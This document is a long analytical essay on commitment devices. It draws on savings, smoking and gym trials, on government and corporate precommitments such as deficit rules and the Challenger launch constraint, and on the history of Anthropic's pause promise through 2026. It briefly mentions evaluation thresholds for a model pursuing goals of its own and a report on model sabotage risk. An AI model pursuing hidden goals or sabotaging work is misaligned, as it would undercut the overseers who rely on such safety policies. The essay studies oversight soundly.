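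Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, used a harsher commitment device. They offered 781 smokers an account at Green Bank, also in the Philippines, where they could deposit money for six months but not withdraw it. The smokers then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got all their money back, and those who failed forfeited it to charity. Eighty-three people, or 11%, signed up. By the end they had deposited an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income.

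The offer raised the share of smokers who passed the six-month test by at least 3 percentage points. The smokers knew the date of that test weeks in advance, so they could pass by giving up for a few days. But Giné and colleagues tested everyone again at 12 months, with a day or two's notice and no money at stake, and the offer still made a difference of 3 to 6 points. Only about 9% to 15% of the control group had quit by then, so this was a large effect, and few other treatments for smoking do as well.

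Even so, 66% of the people who signed up failed the six-month test and lost their money. At the start, 74% of those who signed up had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of the smokers who turned the offer down. Those who signed up were also more likely to say they already avoided places that made them want to smoke, although this difference is less certain after controlling for their other traits. So they seem to have been both more aware of their weakness and more optimistic about beating it, as one would expect of partially naive people.

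The device sometimes helped clients who failed the test. Several reported spending less on cigarettes even though they hadn't managed to stop. Similarly, a lab that breaks a promise to pause might still have moved more slowly, or built some of its safeguards sooner, than it would have without the promise.

### Penalties too weak to hold

John's trial is a closer test of the model than the smoking trial, because she asked savers to choose the penalty in advance, while people in the smoking trial could add to their stake as they went along.

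She worked with a rural bank in the southern Philippines and 913 people, nearly all of them women who managed their household's budget. Bank staff helped them plan how to save for a coming expense, such as school fees or house repairs, then offered half of them, chosen at random, a new account. Clients who opened one promised to make a deposit every week or two and named a penalty that would go to charity if they fell three deposits behind. The minimum penalty was about a day's wage (150 pesos, or 250 for larger savings goals).

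Of the 423 people who heard the offer, 159 signed the contract. A week later the bank collected the opening deposit, the first time the promise cost them anything. By then 45 of the signers, more than a quarter, had changed their minds or didn't have the money. That left 114 people, or 27% of those who heard the offer.

By the date they needed the money, the group that received the offer had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, which had saved 27. But 63 of the 114 clients defaulted. Thirty-one of them lost everything in the account, and 35 never made a deposit after the first. Eighty per cent of all the clients had chosen the lowest penalty the bank allowed.

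Bad luck can't explain most of these defaults. John asked people about illnesses, lost jobs, storms and other emergencies, and found that about 3% had one in a typical week. If emergencies had caused the defaults, clients would have dropped out gradually over several months. Instead, 31% stopped right after the opening deposit.

She also tried to measure how well people knew themselves. She asked them to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers valid for two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. The difference shows how much temptation they expected. She identified present-biased people from a separate set of choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Among present-biased people, those who expected little temptation were more likely to open the account and then default, and when they did open one,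 they chose lower penalties. Those who expected a lot of temptation tended not to open the account, perhaps because they saw that the penalty they needed would be too expensive.

All this fits people whose β̂ was well above their β, but other explanations remain. Clients with less say over the household's money defaulted more often, so some may have signed up and then found that their families objected. John's test classed only 22% of the defaulters as present-biased, compared with 17% of the whole sample. She thinks the test missed many people, since over a third always chose the earlier payment, and she couldn't tell from that whether they were present-biased.

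When the bank invited clients to order the account again, 71% of the defaulters declined. They seem to have learned something about themselves, or at least about the account, and it cost them a day's wage. A lab that learns about itself by failing to pause may already have done the harm the pause was meant to prevent.

In India the devices didn't help even on average. In *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020) studied some 1,700 villagers in Punjab who had high blood pressure or a high risk of it. Doctors advise such patients to have a check-up every two months, and a visit cost 30 rupees, about an hour's wage. Some villagers could pay for visits in advance, so that each visit would be cheaper or even earn them money back. Others could do the same but choose the amount themselves.

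About 14% bought one of these contracts at full price. Over the next six months, 9.5% of the people offered the fixed contract saw the doctor at least once, compared with 9.9% of those who could choose how much to pay in advance and 8.9% of the control group, who paid at each visit. The contracts made no detectable difference. Depending on the contract, 62% to 77% of the buyers never came. People who could choose the amount generally chose less than the fixed contract required.

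Bai and colleagues used these choices to estimate average values of 0.365 for β and 0.795 for β̂, a wider gap than in the worked example above. A lab with those values, facing a gain of 90 and a harm of 100, would think a penalty of 10.5 was enough when it needed 53.5. The estimates depend on the assumptions of their model, and there is no reason to expect an AI company to have the same β and β̂ as patients in rural Punjab. But the estimates do suggest that the numbers in the example aren't far-fetched.

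Bai and colleagues also found in simulations that contracts with slightly larger advance payments would have left people even worse off. John's model explains why. Raising a penalty that is still too small to change what someone does only increases what they lose. If a company's board responds to criticism of a weak penalty by making it slightly stronger, the company may behave exactly as before and lose more.

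### Deadlines

A 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch was the best-known evidence on this subject for more than two decades, but *Psychological Science* retracted it on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). The paper reported that people who could set their own deadlines chose to do so, and did better than people with only a final deadline but worse than people whose deadlines somebody else had spaced evenly. The result would appeal to anyone who thinks labs should let outsiders write their commitments, but it can no longer be used as evidence.

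The paper had two main experiments, one on students' essays and one on proofreading. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, showed that 18 of the 20 people in one proofreading group had each corrected exactly the same number of errors as someone else on each of three texts. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they found that someone had altered the final grades of 13 students in the essay experiment, 12 of them in the direction that supported the paper's argument. Wertenbroch, who never had the data, accepts that much or all of it is false and asked for the retraction. Ariely has said that the data can't be trusted and that he isn't sure how this happened.

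Ariely also co-wrote the sexual arousal study discussed earlier. Retraction Watch does not list it as retracted or in doubt, but it deserves less weight than it would otherwise get.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 participants. Each had three weeks to correct three long, tedious texts. They earned 20 cents per error found and lost $2 for each day late. About 90% of those who could set themselves early deadlines did so, and they spread them out sensibly. But people did about equally well on errors found, days late and money earned whether they set their own deadlines, were given deadlines by the experimenters or had only a final deadline. Many never finished, and even the group that completed the most handed in only 52% of the texts.

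Deadlines can also make people less likely to finish a task. Hyndman and Bisin describe an earlier trial in which students could earn $95 by studying for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60% managed it when they could arrange the hours as they liked, but only about 40% did when they also had to meet a weekly quota. In Hyndman and Bisin's own experiment, people with strict deadlines put the work off until shortly before each one, then found it harder than they had expected. A lab that promises to have its safeguards ready by a fixed date could easily delay and underestimate the work in the same way.

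### Who signs up

A lab's willingness to bind itself may not show that it knows its own weaknesses. The best evidence comes from *Who Chooses Commitment?*, in which Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts that would penalise them for missing a target for gym visits. Many signed up, and the contracts got people to exercise more. But about half of those who took a contract to go to the gym more often also took one to go less often.

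Hardly anyone can need help with both. Some of those who signed up probably misunderstood the offer or said yes because someone asked. Carrera and colleagues also measured how time-inconsistent people were and how time-inconsistent they thought they were, and neither was strongly related to who signed up. When the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell.

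That fits John's finding that present-biased people who expected strong temptation avoided her account. People who see themselves accurately may realize that the penalty offered is too small to work, or that a large enough one would cost too much. If the same is true of companies, a lab that refuses to promise a pause might have a more realistic view of itself than one that promises readily, although it might also just not want to pause. A promise with a small penalty is weak evidence that a lab understands how it will behave.

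Carrera and colleagues estimate that their contracts left people worse off overall, and that paying people for each visit would have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently. The equivalent for a lab would be to make pausing easier, for example by having customers or governments reward it, instead of making it harder to carry on.

### What makes a penalty hold

John collected results from other trials to compare with her own. The table lists some of them, with the share of people who accepted each offer and the share of those who then kept their promise.

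| Promise | Loss for failing | Accepted | Followed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a chosen amount in a locked account | Savings stay locked | 28% | 10% |
| Lose weight | A bet, $143 on average | Only people who bet took part | 20% |
| Stop smoking | Everything in the account | 11% | 34% |
| Save by regular instalments | A chosen penalty, mostly 150 to 300 pesos | 27% | 45% |
| Never go 14 days without visiting the gym | A stake, $58 on average | 12% | 63% |
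| Reach a daily target for data entry | Half the day's earnings | 36% | 97% |

The trials differ in almost every way, so comparing them can only suggest what works. In the data-entry trial by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, workers chose cautious targets for themselves, but the researchers set a large penalty. In John's trial, savers could set their own penalty, and most chose the smallest one available.

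Large penalties are not always enough. The people who bet on losing weight had $143 at stake on average, and four out of five lost the money. A penalty has to cover the gap between the temptation and how much the person will actually care about the harm, and losing weight is harder than entering data. In the smoking trial, those who passed had staked about 1,080 pesos and those who failed about 277. But the smokers decided how much to deposit as they went along, and those already failing had good reason to stop, so the difference is not good evidence that larger stakes work better. None of these trials assigned penalties of different sizes at random, which would be the way to settle the question.

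It also matters who holds the stake. The smokers had handed their money to the bank, so they couldn't decide at the last minute to keep it. John's clients could name a penalty of any size, and some went as high as 1,200 pesos, but the bank could take only what was in the account. A client who named a large penalty and then made no more deposits lost only her opening balance. A lab's promise to pay a penalty has the same flaw if the lab still has the money when the penalty comes due and can rewrite the promise, just as Coleridge could overrule the porters he had hired to keep him out of druggists' shops.

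Some commitment devices go further and take away the choice. John mentions a trial in which farmers could have their harvest proceeds paid automatically into a locked account. Those who signed up had to follow through, but only 5.5% of the farmers wanted this arrangement.

Finally, a penalty works better if it comes soon. John offered another quarter of her sample the same kind of locked account that Ashraf, Karlan and Yin had tested. More people accepted it (42%) than accepted the account with instalments, but it raised savings by only 148 pesos on average, about a third as much as the instalment account did, and 79% of those who opened one never made another deposit. Someone who stopped paying instalments had to pay her penalty within a few weeks, while someone who neglected a locked account lost nothing at first. If she had chosen a date, she got her small opening deposit back then. If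 she had chosen a target amount, the deposit stayed locked until she reached it, and the bank's fees for inactive accounts, which usually began only after two years, could eventually use it up. The two accounts also had different requirements, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

If a penalty comes later, as with a fine that arrives after two years in court or slow damage to a reputation, present bias in the model shrinks it along with the harm. The lab then pauses only if β(H + P) ≥ G. With a gain of 90, a harm of 100 and a β of 0.4, an immediate penalty of 50 is enough to stop the lab, but a delayed one has to be at least 125. The lab believes its β is 0.7 (its β̂), so it would think a delayed penalty of about 29 was enough.

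## Precommitments by companies and governments that held or failed

The savers and smokers in those trials answered mostly to themselves. A lab has a board, lawyers, investors and thousands of staff, so it might keep its promises better or worse than a smoker does. Governments and companies have often promised to hold back under a stated condition, and in some cases the condition later arose.

### Do organisations misjudge themselves?

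People usually make an organisation's promises when calm and have to keep them later under pressure. For an AI lab, part of that pressure comes from money already committed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about who has the authority to stop work at AI companies, cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Like the temptation in the experiments with mugs and quiz answers, this pressure is not physical.

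An organisation can also be inconsistent even if none of its members is. The people who made a promise may leave before it falls due, and their successors may not feel bound by it. Similarly, a politician who expects to lose office can gain from spending now and leaving the repayment to somebody else. A parliament of such politicians would act as if it had present bias, even if no member showed that bias in their own affairs.

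Organisations, however, deliberate. They can keep records, consult people who disagree and give the decision to someone with less at stake, which a smoker at a party is unlikely to do. Incentives alone may also explain why a lab fails to pause, since even an unbiased lab may carry on if the gain exceeds the harm.

Testing directly for overconfidence would require leaders' forecasts of how likely they were to obey their own rule, to compare with what they did. None of the cases below includes such a forecast, but the design of the rule gives a weaker clue. Leaders would have little reason to attach serious penalties to a rule they privately meant to ignore. If they expected to be tempted, they would try to give someone else control of the decision. Sincere but overconfident leaders would therefore be expected to make a rule that carries serious penalties but that they can still undo, though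 such a rule could equally be a political compromise.

### Targets that moved when they began to bind

In December 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a maximum federal deficit for each of six years, falling from $171.9 billion to zero. In most years, if the forecast deficit was more than $10 billion over the target, the president had to order automatic spending cuts, half from defense and half from other programs. Many programs, such as Social Security, were exempt. Congress did not specify which taxes would rise or which programs would shrink to meet the targets. Senator Phil Gramm, who co-sponsored the act, later said that the aim was to have the threat of the cuts "force compromise and action", never to trigger them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011).

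The first cuts, for 1986, went ahead. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank in Washington, says this was largely because lawmakers knew the size of those cuts when they passed the law. Later years were harder. In July 1986 the Supreme Court also struck down the mechanism for ordering cuts, because it let an official of Congress dictate to the president. Congress repaired the mechanism in 1987 and also rewrote the targets.

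| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Target set in 1987 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 108 | 144 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 |
| 1992 | | 28 |
| 1993 | | 0 |

The new target for 1988 was the same as the old one for 1987. The deficit then had to fall by only $8 billion the next year, and by $36 billion a year after that, as before. Present bias would lead people to postpone the effort and keep the distant promise nearly intact, but so would ordinary politics, since the 1989 fiscal year began a month before a presidential election.

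By August 1990 the projected deficit for the coming fiscal year was $165.2 billion, against a target of $64 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Initial Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990) put the necessary cuts at 41.8% for defense programs and 38.0% for nondefense programs. The percentages were so high because the law exempted so much spending. Only about $121 billion of the $982 billion in nondefense spending was subject to across-the-board cuts. President George H. W. Bush had also exempted military pay; without that exemption, the defense cut would have been 25%. In October the White House budget office, whose estimate was binding, still put the cuts at about a third.

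Nobody was going to cut a third of the defense programs still open to cuts, so Bush and Congress instead agreed on a five-year plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion and replaced the targets with limits on new spending and tax laws. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings failed as a promise to balance the budget by 1991, but as a threat it did roughly what Gramm wanted, since lawmakers reached their agreement while facing the cuts. Most of John's savers chose penalties too small to change their behavior, while Congress's penalty was too large for anybody to carry out. A lab that promises to stop for as long as it takes could have the same problem as Congress, and a promise to stop for two months might be easier to believe.

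The replacement rules were better designed in one respect. They required new laws on taxes and benefits to pay for themselves. Legislators control whether new laws do that, whereas the deficit also depends on the economy. Congress extended the rules twice. But in December 2002, when the rules were about to force cuts, Congress reset the running total of the laws' net cost to zero with wide support in both chambers, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

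The European Union's deficit rules had a similar history. Under the treaty and its protocol, member states were supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added strict deadlines and spelled out the sanctions. A euro country that ignored repeated warnings would have to make a deposit that earned no interest, which could become a fine after two years. According to Dutzler and Hable's *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* (2005), governments adopted the pact mainly on Germany's initiative, partly out of fear that countries would relax once they had joined the euro.

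The Council, in which the member states vote, decided each step. In November 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked it to find that France and Germany had done too little about their deficits and to give them formal notice, the last step before sanctions. The request did not win the required majority. Dutzler and Hable attribute this to countries that had excessive deficits, or expected to, backing one another. The Council put both procedures on hold and gave France and Germany until 2005 to comply.

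The Commission and the Council were close on substance. The Commission had itself proposed the extra year. It wanted France to cut its deficit by 1% of GDP in 2004 and Germany by 0.8%, while the Council settled for 0.8% and 0.6%. But the Council would not ask for these cuts in the form that would bring sanctions closer. It argued that the economy had worsened so much that its earlier recommendations were obsolete, and it may have been right.

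The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice annulled the Council's decision to put the procedures on hold because the Council had departed from its own rules (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). But the court also held that when a vote fails, there is no decision to annul. King (2004), in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*, wrote that this appeared to leave the Council free to ignore the Commission's next recommendations as well. A lab's leaders could similarly escape a promise to pause by never formally declaring that the trigger had occurred.

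Of these cases, Germany's looks most like a government misjudging its own future restraint. It probably would not have pushed for sanctions if it had expected Germany to be one of the first countries to face them. People in Dunning's experiments made a similar mistake when they thought that a budgeting service would help others but not themselves. But Germany's government changed in 1998, so the politicians who needed to escape the promise had not made it.

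### A constraint that one manager could waive

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the two booster rockets on NASA's space shuttle. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that when boosters came back with burnt rings, NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

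In June 1985 engineers discovered that the main ring in one nozzle joint had never sealed and that hot gas had started to erode the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall center, responded by imposing a "launch constraint". Under Marshall's definition, a problem with this status blocked each launch until engineers had fixed it or had sufficient grounds to conclude that it would not recur on that flight.

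Mulloy, who had imposed the constraint himself and had the authority to waive it, then waived it for each of the next six flights and again for Challenger's final flight. When the commission asked him what a constraint meant, he said it meant presenting the latest data at the review before each flight, to check that the damage was still within past experience. Under that definition, flights could continue without a repair.

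The Presidential Commission found that the more senior managers who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers, although NASA's rules required such constraints to be reported to the next level. The day before the accident, the launch team asked everyone to name any constraints on launching the next morning, and nobody mentioned the boosters. That evening Thiokol's engineers argued against launching in the cold, and the company at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Its managers then reversed that advice over the engineers' objections, and the people who made the final decision never heard about the disagreement.

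The joint that failed on Challenger was a different type from the nozzle joint that had prompted the launch constraint. Enforcing the constraint would have grounded the shuttle for a while, but NASA could have fixed the nozzle joint and resumed flights without changing the other type. So enforcement might only have delayed the accident.

NASA was trying to work up to 24 flights a year at the time, and grounding the fleet would have made that impossible. A single waiver must have seemed minor by comparison, especially after the previous flight had come home safely. The case also gives reason to doubt that deliberation protects organisations. NASA had several layers of review, and engineers saw the danger and put it in writing, but their warnings stopped one or two levels below the people who needed them. Rosenbacke and colleagues present the countdown to a rocket launch as a good model of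 control, because the controller asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" stops the launch. Before Challenger, however, the man who could have said no because of the boosters had already persuaded himself not to.

### Promises that lapsed quietly

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. By the companies' own reports, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets before the outcome was due.

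Some of those 320 had replaced the target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Others seem to have dropped it because they were going to miss it. Among those whose results the researchers could calculate, 63% would have missed their target. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

Companies that missed a target faced almost no consequences. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, the tone of media coverage or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Environmental ratings for these companies as a group did not fall, although announcing a target had improved both ratings and coverage. Only three of the 88 failures made the news, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. Shares in two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell by about 6% and 4% relative to expectations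 around the time of the articles. Two companies are weak evidence, but a manager who noticed would conclude that it is safer not to disclose a missed target.

The difficulty of the promise also mattered. Companies met their targets most often in industries that emit relatively little, such as health care and finance, and least often in materials and energy. Companies whose emissions received more media coverage met their targets more often and dropped them less often. These are only correlations, and the overall success rate is probably too high, because the researchers relied on self-reported progress and left out companies that had stopped reporting emissions data. Even so, well over half of these companies apparently kept an unenforced promise, so organisations don't always overrate their ability to keep promises.

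*Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), a later study by the same researchers, examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall in response. The companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more, so investors' reactions may help distinguish serious promises from empty ones. Investors apparently noticed when a promise was going to cost money. If no investors in an AI lab object to its promise to pause, they may not expect the lab to keep it.

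### Halts that took effect

On 9 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 7% shortly after the market opened, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. The same size of fall halted trading again on 12, 16 and 18 March, according to the New York Stock Exchange. The market-wide "circuit breaker" halts trading automatically when the index falls by 7%, 13% or 20%, according to a summary on the legal website JD Supra.

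When market-wide circuit breakers halted trading, nobody had to decide whether the fall in prices was dangerous enough to justify it. No exchange could stay open and take business from the others, because they had all adopted the same rules, according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021), which the exchanges set up afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a study of the four halts, found that prices swung more widely just after trading resumed, but that on balance the halts helped to steady the market.

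Clinical trials are a closer comparison, because stopping one requires human judgment and can ruin a company's plans for a drug. Since the 1960s, many large trials have had a monitoring committee that looks at the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping. Its voting members are usually independent of the trial's researchers and sponsor, and may have to advise against the interests of both, according to the casebook *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*. Before anyone sees data, the organisers agree on statistical boundaries, which are results so good or so bad that the committee should consider recommending a stop. But the committee only advises. According to the trade magazine *Applied Clinical Trials*, someone on the trial's steering committee, which the sponsor often leads, must have the authority to accept the advice.

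Sponsors do sometimes stop a drug trial for safety. PSI CRO's *The Evolution of DSMBs in Clinical Research*, a guide from a company that runs trials, gives ALTITUDE as an example. That trial tested aliskiren in people with type 2 diabetes who also had kidney or heart disease, and the sponsor ended it early because patients on the drug were having more cardiovascular problems.

Drug companies sometimes give up little by stopping a trial, though. Some trials end early because the drug works, as in the heart failure trial that Wittes, Boissel and colleagues describe in *Stopping the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study Early for Efficacy*. And a drug that harms the patients it is meant to help has already lost most of its value to the company. With AI, the ability that makes a model dangerous is often part of what makes it valuable. A model that can break into computer systems can also find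 the flaws that customers will pay to have fixed. An AI lab therefore has a stronger reason than a drug company to carry on after a bad test result.

### What separates the cases

The table compares the six rules.

| Case | Rule | Who could waive or change it | Cost of obeying | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deficit targets | Automatic cuts if the forecast deficit exceeds a yearly target | Congress and the president, by passing a law | By October 1990, about a third of the spending open to cuts | First cuts made; targets eased in 1987 and replaced in 1990 |
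| EU deficit rules | Warnings, then a deposit and a fine, for deficits above 3% of GDP | The Council, by failing to reach a majority | Unpopular savings during a slowdown, and possibly sanctions | Procedures on hold in 2003; court ruling changed little |
| Shuttle launch constraint | No launch until the O-ring problem is fixed or unlikely to recur | The manager who imposed it | Grounding the fleet | Waived for every flight |
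| Emissions targets for 2020 | Cut emissions by a chosen amount | The company | Low in some industries, high in others | 61% met, 8.5% missed, 31% dropped from reports |
| Stock market circuit breakers | Automatic halt after a 7% fall | No single exchange | Fifteen minutes of trading, for everyone | Four halts in March 2020 |
| Monitoring of clinical trials | Independent committee may advise stopping, using boundaries set in advance | Often a steering committee led by the sponsor | The trial, and perhaps the drug | ALTITUDE and others stopped early |

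Six cases are too few to support firm conclusions, particularly since they were chosen because they are well known. Failures tend to become well known when they are spectacular, and a guide to monitoring committees is more likely to describe a sponsor that followed its committee's advice than one that ignored it.

Subject to that caution, in the cases that failed, the people who stood to lose by obeying the rule could usually set it aside themselves. The shuttle is the clearest example, because one person held both powers. In the cases that held, either no one had to decide or people with no stake in the outcome gave the advice.

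A precise, automatic trigger was not enough to make Gramm-Rudman-Hollings hold. Its deficit targets were set to the dollar, and Congress changed them. Stock exchanges can also change their trading-halt rules, but not in the minutes between a fall in prices and a halt. Congress could see the cuts coming months or years ahead, and companies with emissions targets had as much warning. The only cuts under the original deficit targets that went through as planned were those for 1986, which took effect almost as soon as the law passed. AI labs will often be able to see a trigger coming months ahead, which gives them time to prepare their safeguards or rewrite the rule.

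The rules that held were also much easier to obey. A fifteen-minute trading halt is a trivial sacrifice, particularly when every competitor has to stop too. The study of emissions targets shows the same pattern, with companies keeping their promises most often where emissions were low to begin with, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from good design. If the circuit breaker had closed one exchange for six months while the others stayed open, that exchange might well have found a way around it. Neither of the rules that held required an organisation to give up something it still badly wanted while its rivals carried on, as a pause commitment may require of a lab.

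### AI companies' promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House that were less demanding than a promise to pause. Nine more companies signed up over the following year. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly what the models could and couldn't do, but nobody was assigned to check that the companies did these things.

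In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

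The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real power. The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, entirely because they give Palantir no points in their text and full marks in their table of scores. Either way, at least ten companies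 scored zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because the researchers counted only what companies had published, and just one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might reasonably choose not to disclose how it protects its model weights, for example. The scoring could also be generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, including several that don't make such models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

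Some commitments were so vague that almost any effort would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether a company would have done the same without the promise. None of the eight commitments required a company to stop anything, so OpenAI's 83% is little evidence of whether it would pause.

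## Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

Unlike the White House commitments, Anthropic's September 2023 policy included a promise to pause. The company widened the exception to that promise in 2024 and withdrew the promise in February 2026, without ever having paused under it. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model, apparently without any obligation to do so.

### The wording from 2023 to 2025

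Anthropic built the first version of its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, and more capable models needed higher levels. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company couldn't keep up with the safety procedures. Anthropic was more emphatic in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. It called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and added that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

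The first exception clause was narrow. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary for the research centre GovAI. The example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would hardly have qualified.

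In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. It repeated that sentence in both 2025 versions. But version 2.0 also widened an exception that appeared only in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. So from 2024 the main promise no longer clearly applied in a close race against a careless rival.

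Anthropic also made smaller changes to its commitments shortly before those commitments would have applied. In 2023 it had promised to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a related commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, because dangerous abilities didn't fall neatly into levels. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. In its change log, Anthropic explains that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that these people were more likely to bypass a model's safeguards than to steal the model. The explanation is reasonable, but the change made the new standard easier to meet just as it took effect.

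| Version | When Anthropic would stop | What would let it carry on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Whenever it lacked measures to keep catastrophic risk acceptable | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
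| 3.0 (February 2026) | When a model could automate AI research and Anthropic either had a clear lead or knew that its rivals were careful | Any other situation |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | The same, and it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | Any other situation, after considering a pause |

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In version 3.0, a complete rewrite, Anthropic removed the general promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It kept a promise to delay only for the two cases in the table. Even when Anthropic is in the lead, that promise ends once it no longer believes the lead is significant.

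Anthropic also split its safeguards into those it would adopt regardless of its rivals and those it recommended for the whole industry. Security strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model moved to the second group. Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the policy's starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards for future models and could invoke an exception to relax them if its rivals did less. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do more or if it has a clear lead, so it no longer needs an exception to proceed without the stricter ones.

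Another change affected a threshold that Anthropic's models were already close to. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

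Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and the channels through which staff can report violations. It also began publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it believes their benefits justify the risk. These reports include models that the company uses only internally, if they pose significant extra risk. Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which it sets public goals and grades its own progress, but it says the goals are not hard commitments.

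### The case for dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gives his own reasons for the change, more frankly than the company does.

Karnofsky's case starts from the familiar objection to one company pausing alone. Anthropic adds that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind would see a lone pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company's call for everyone to slow down is more persuasive while the company is still ahead.

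The trigger would probably also come too early to convince anyone. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity". A company that paused in that zone would be asking governments and rivals to act on evidence that it didn't itself find conclusive.

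The next levels would also have demanded far more. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People at the company generally understood that it would then have to protect its models from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. He did not think either would be a good idea for Anthropic.

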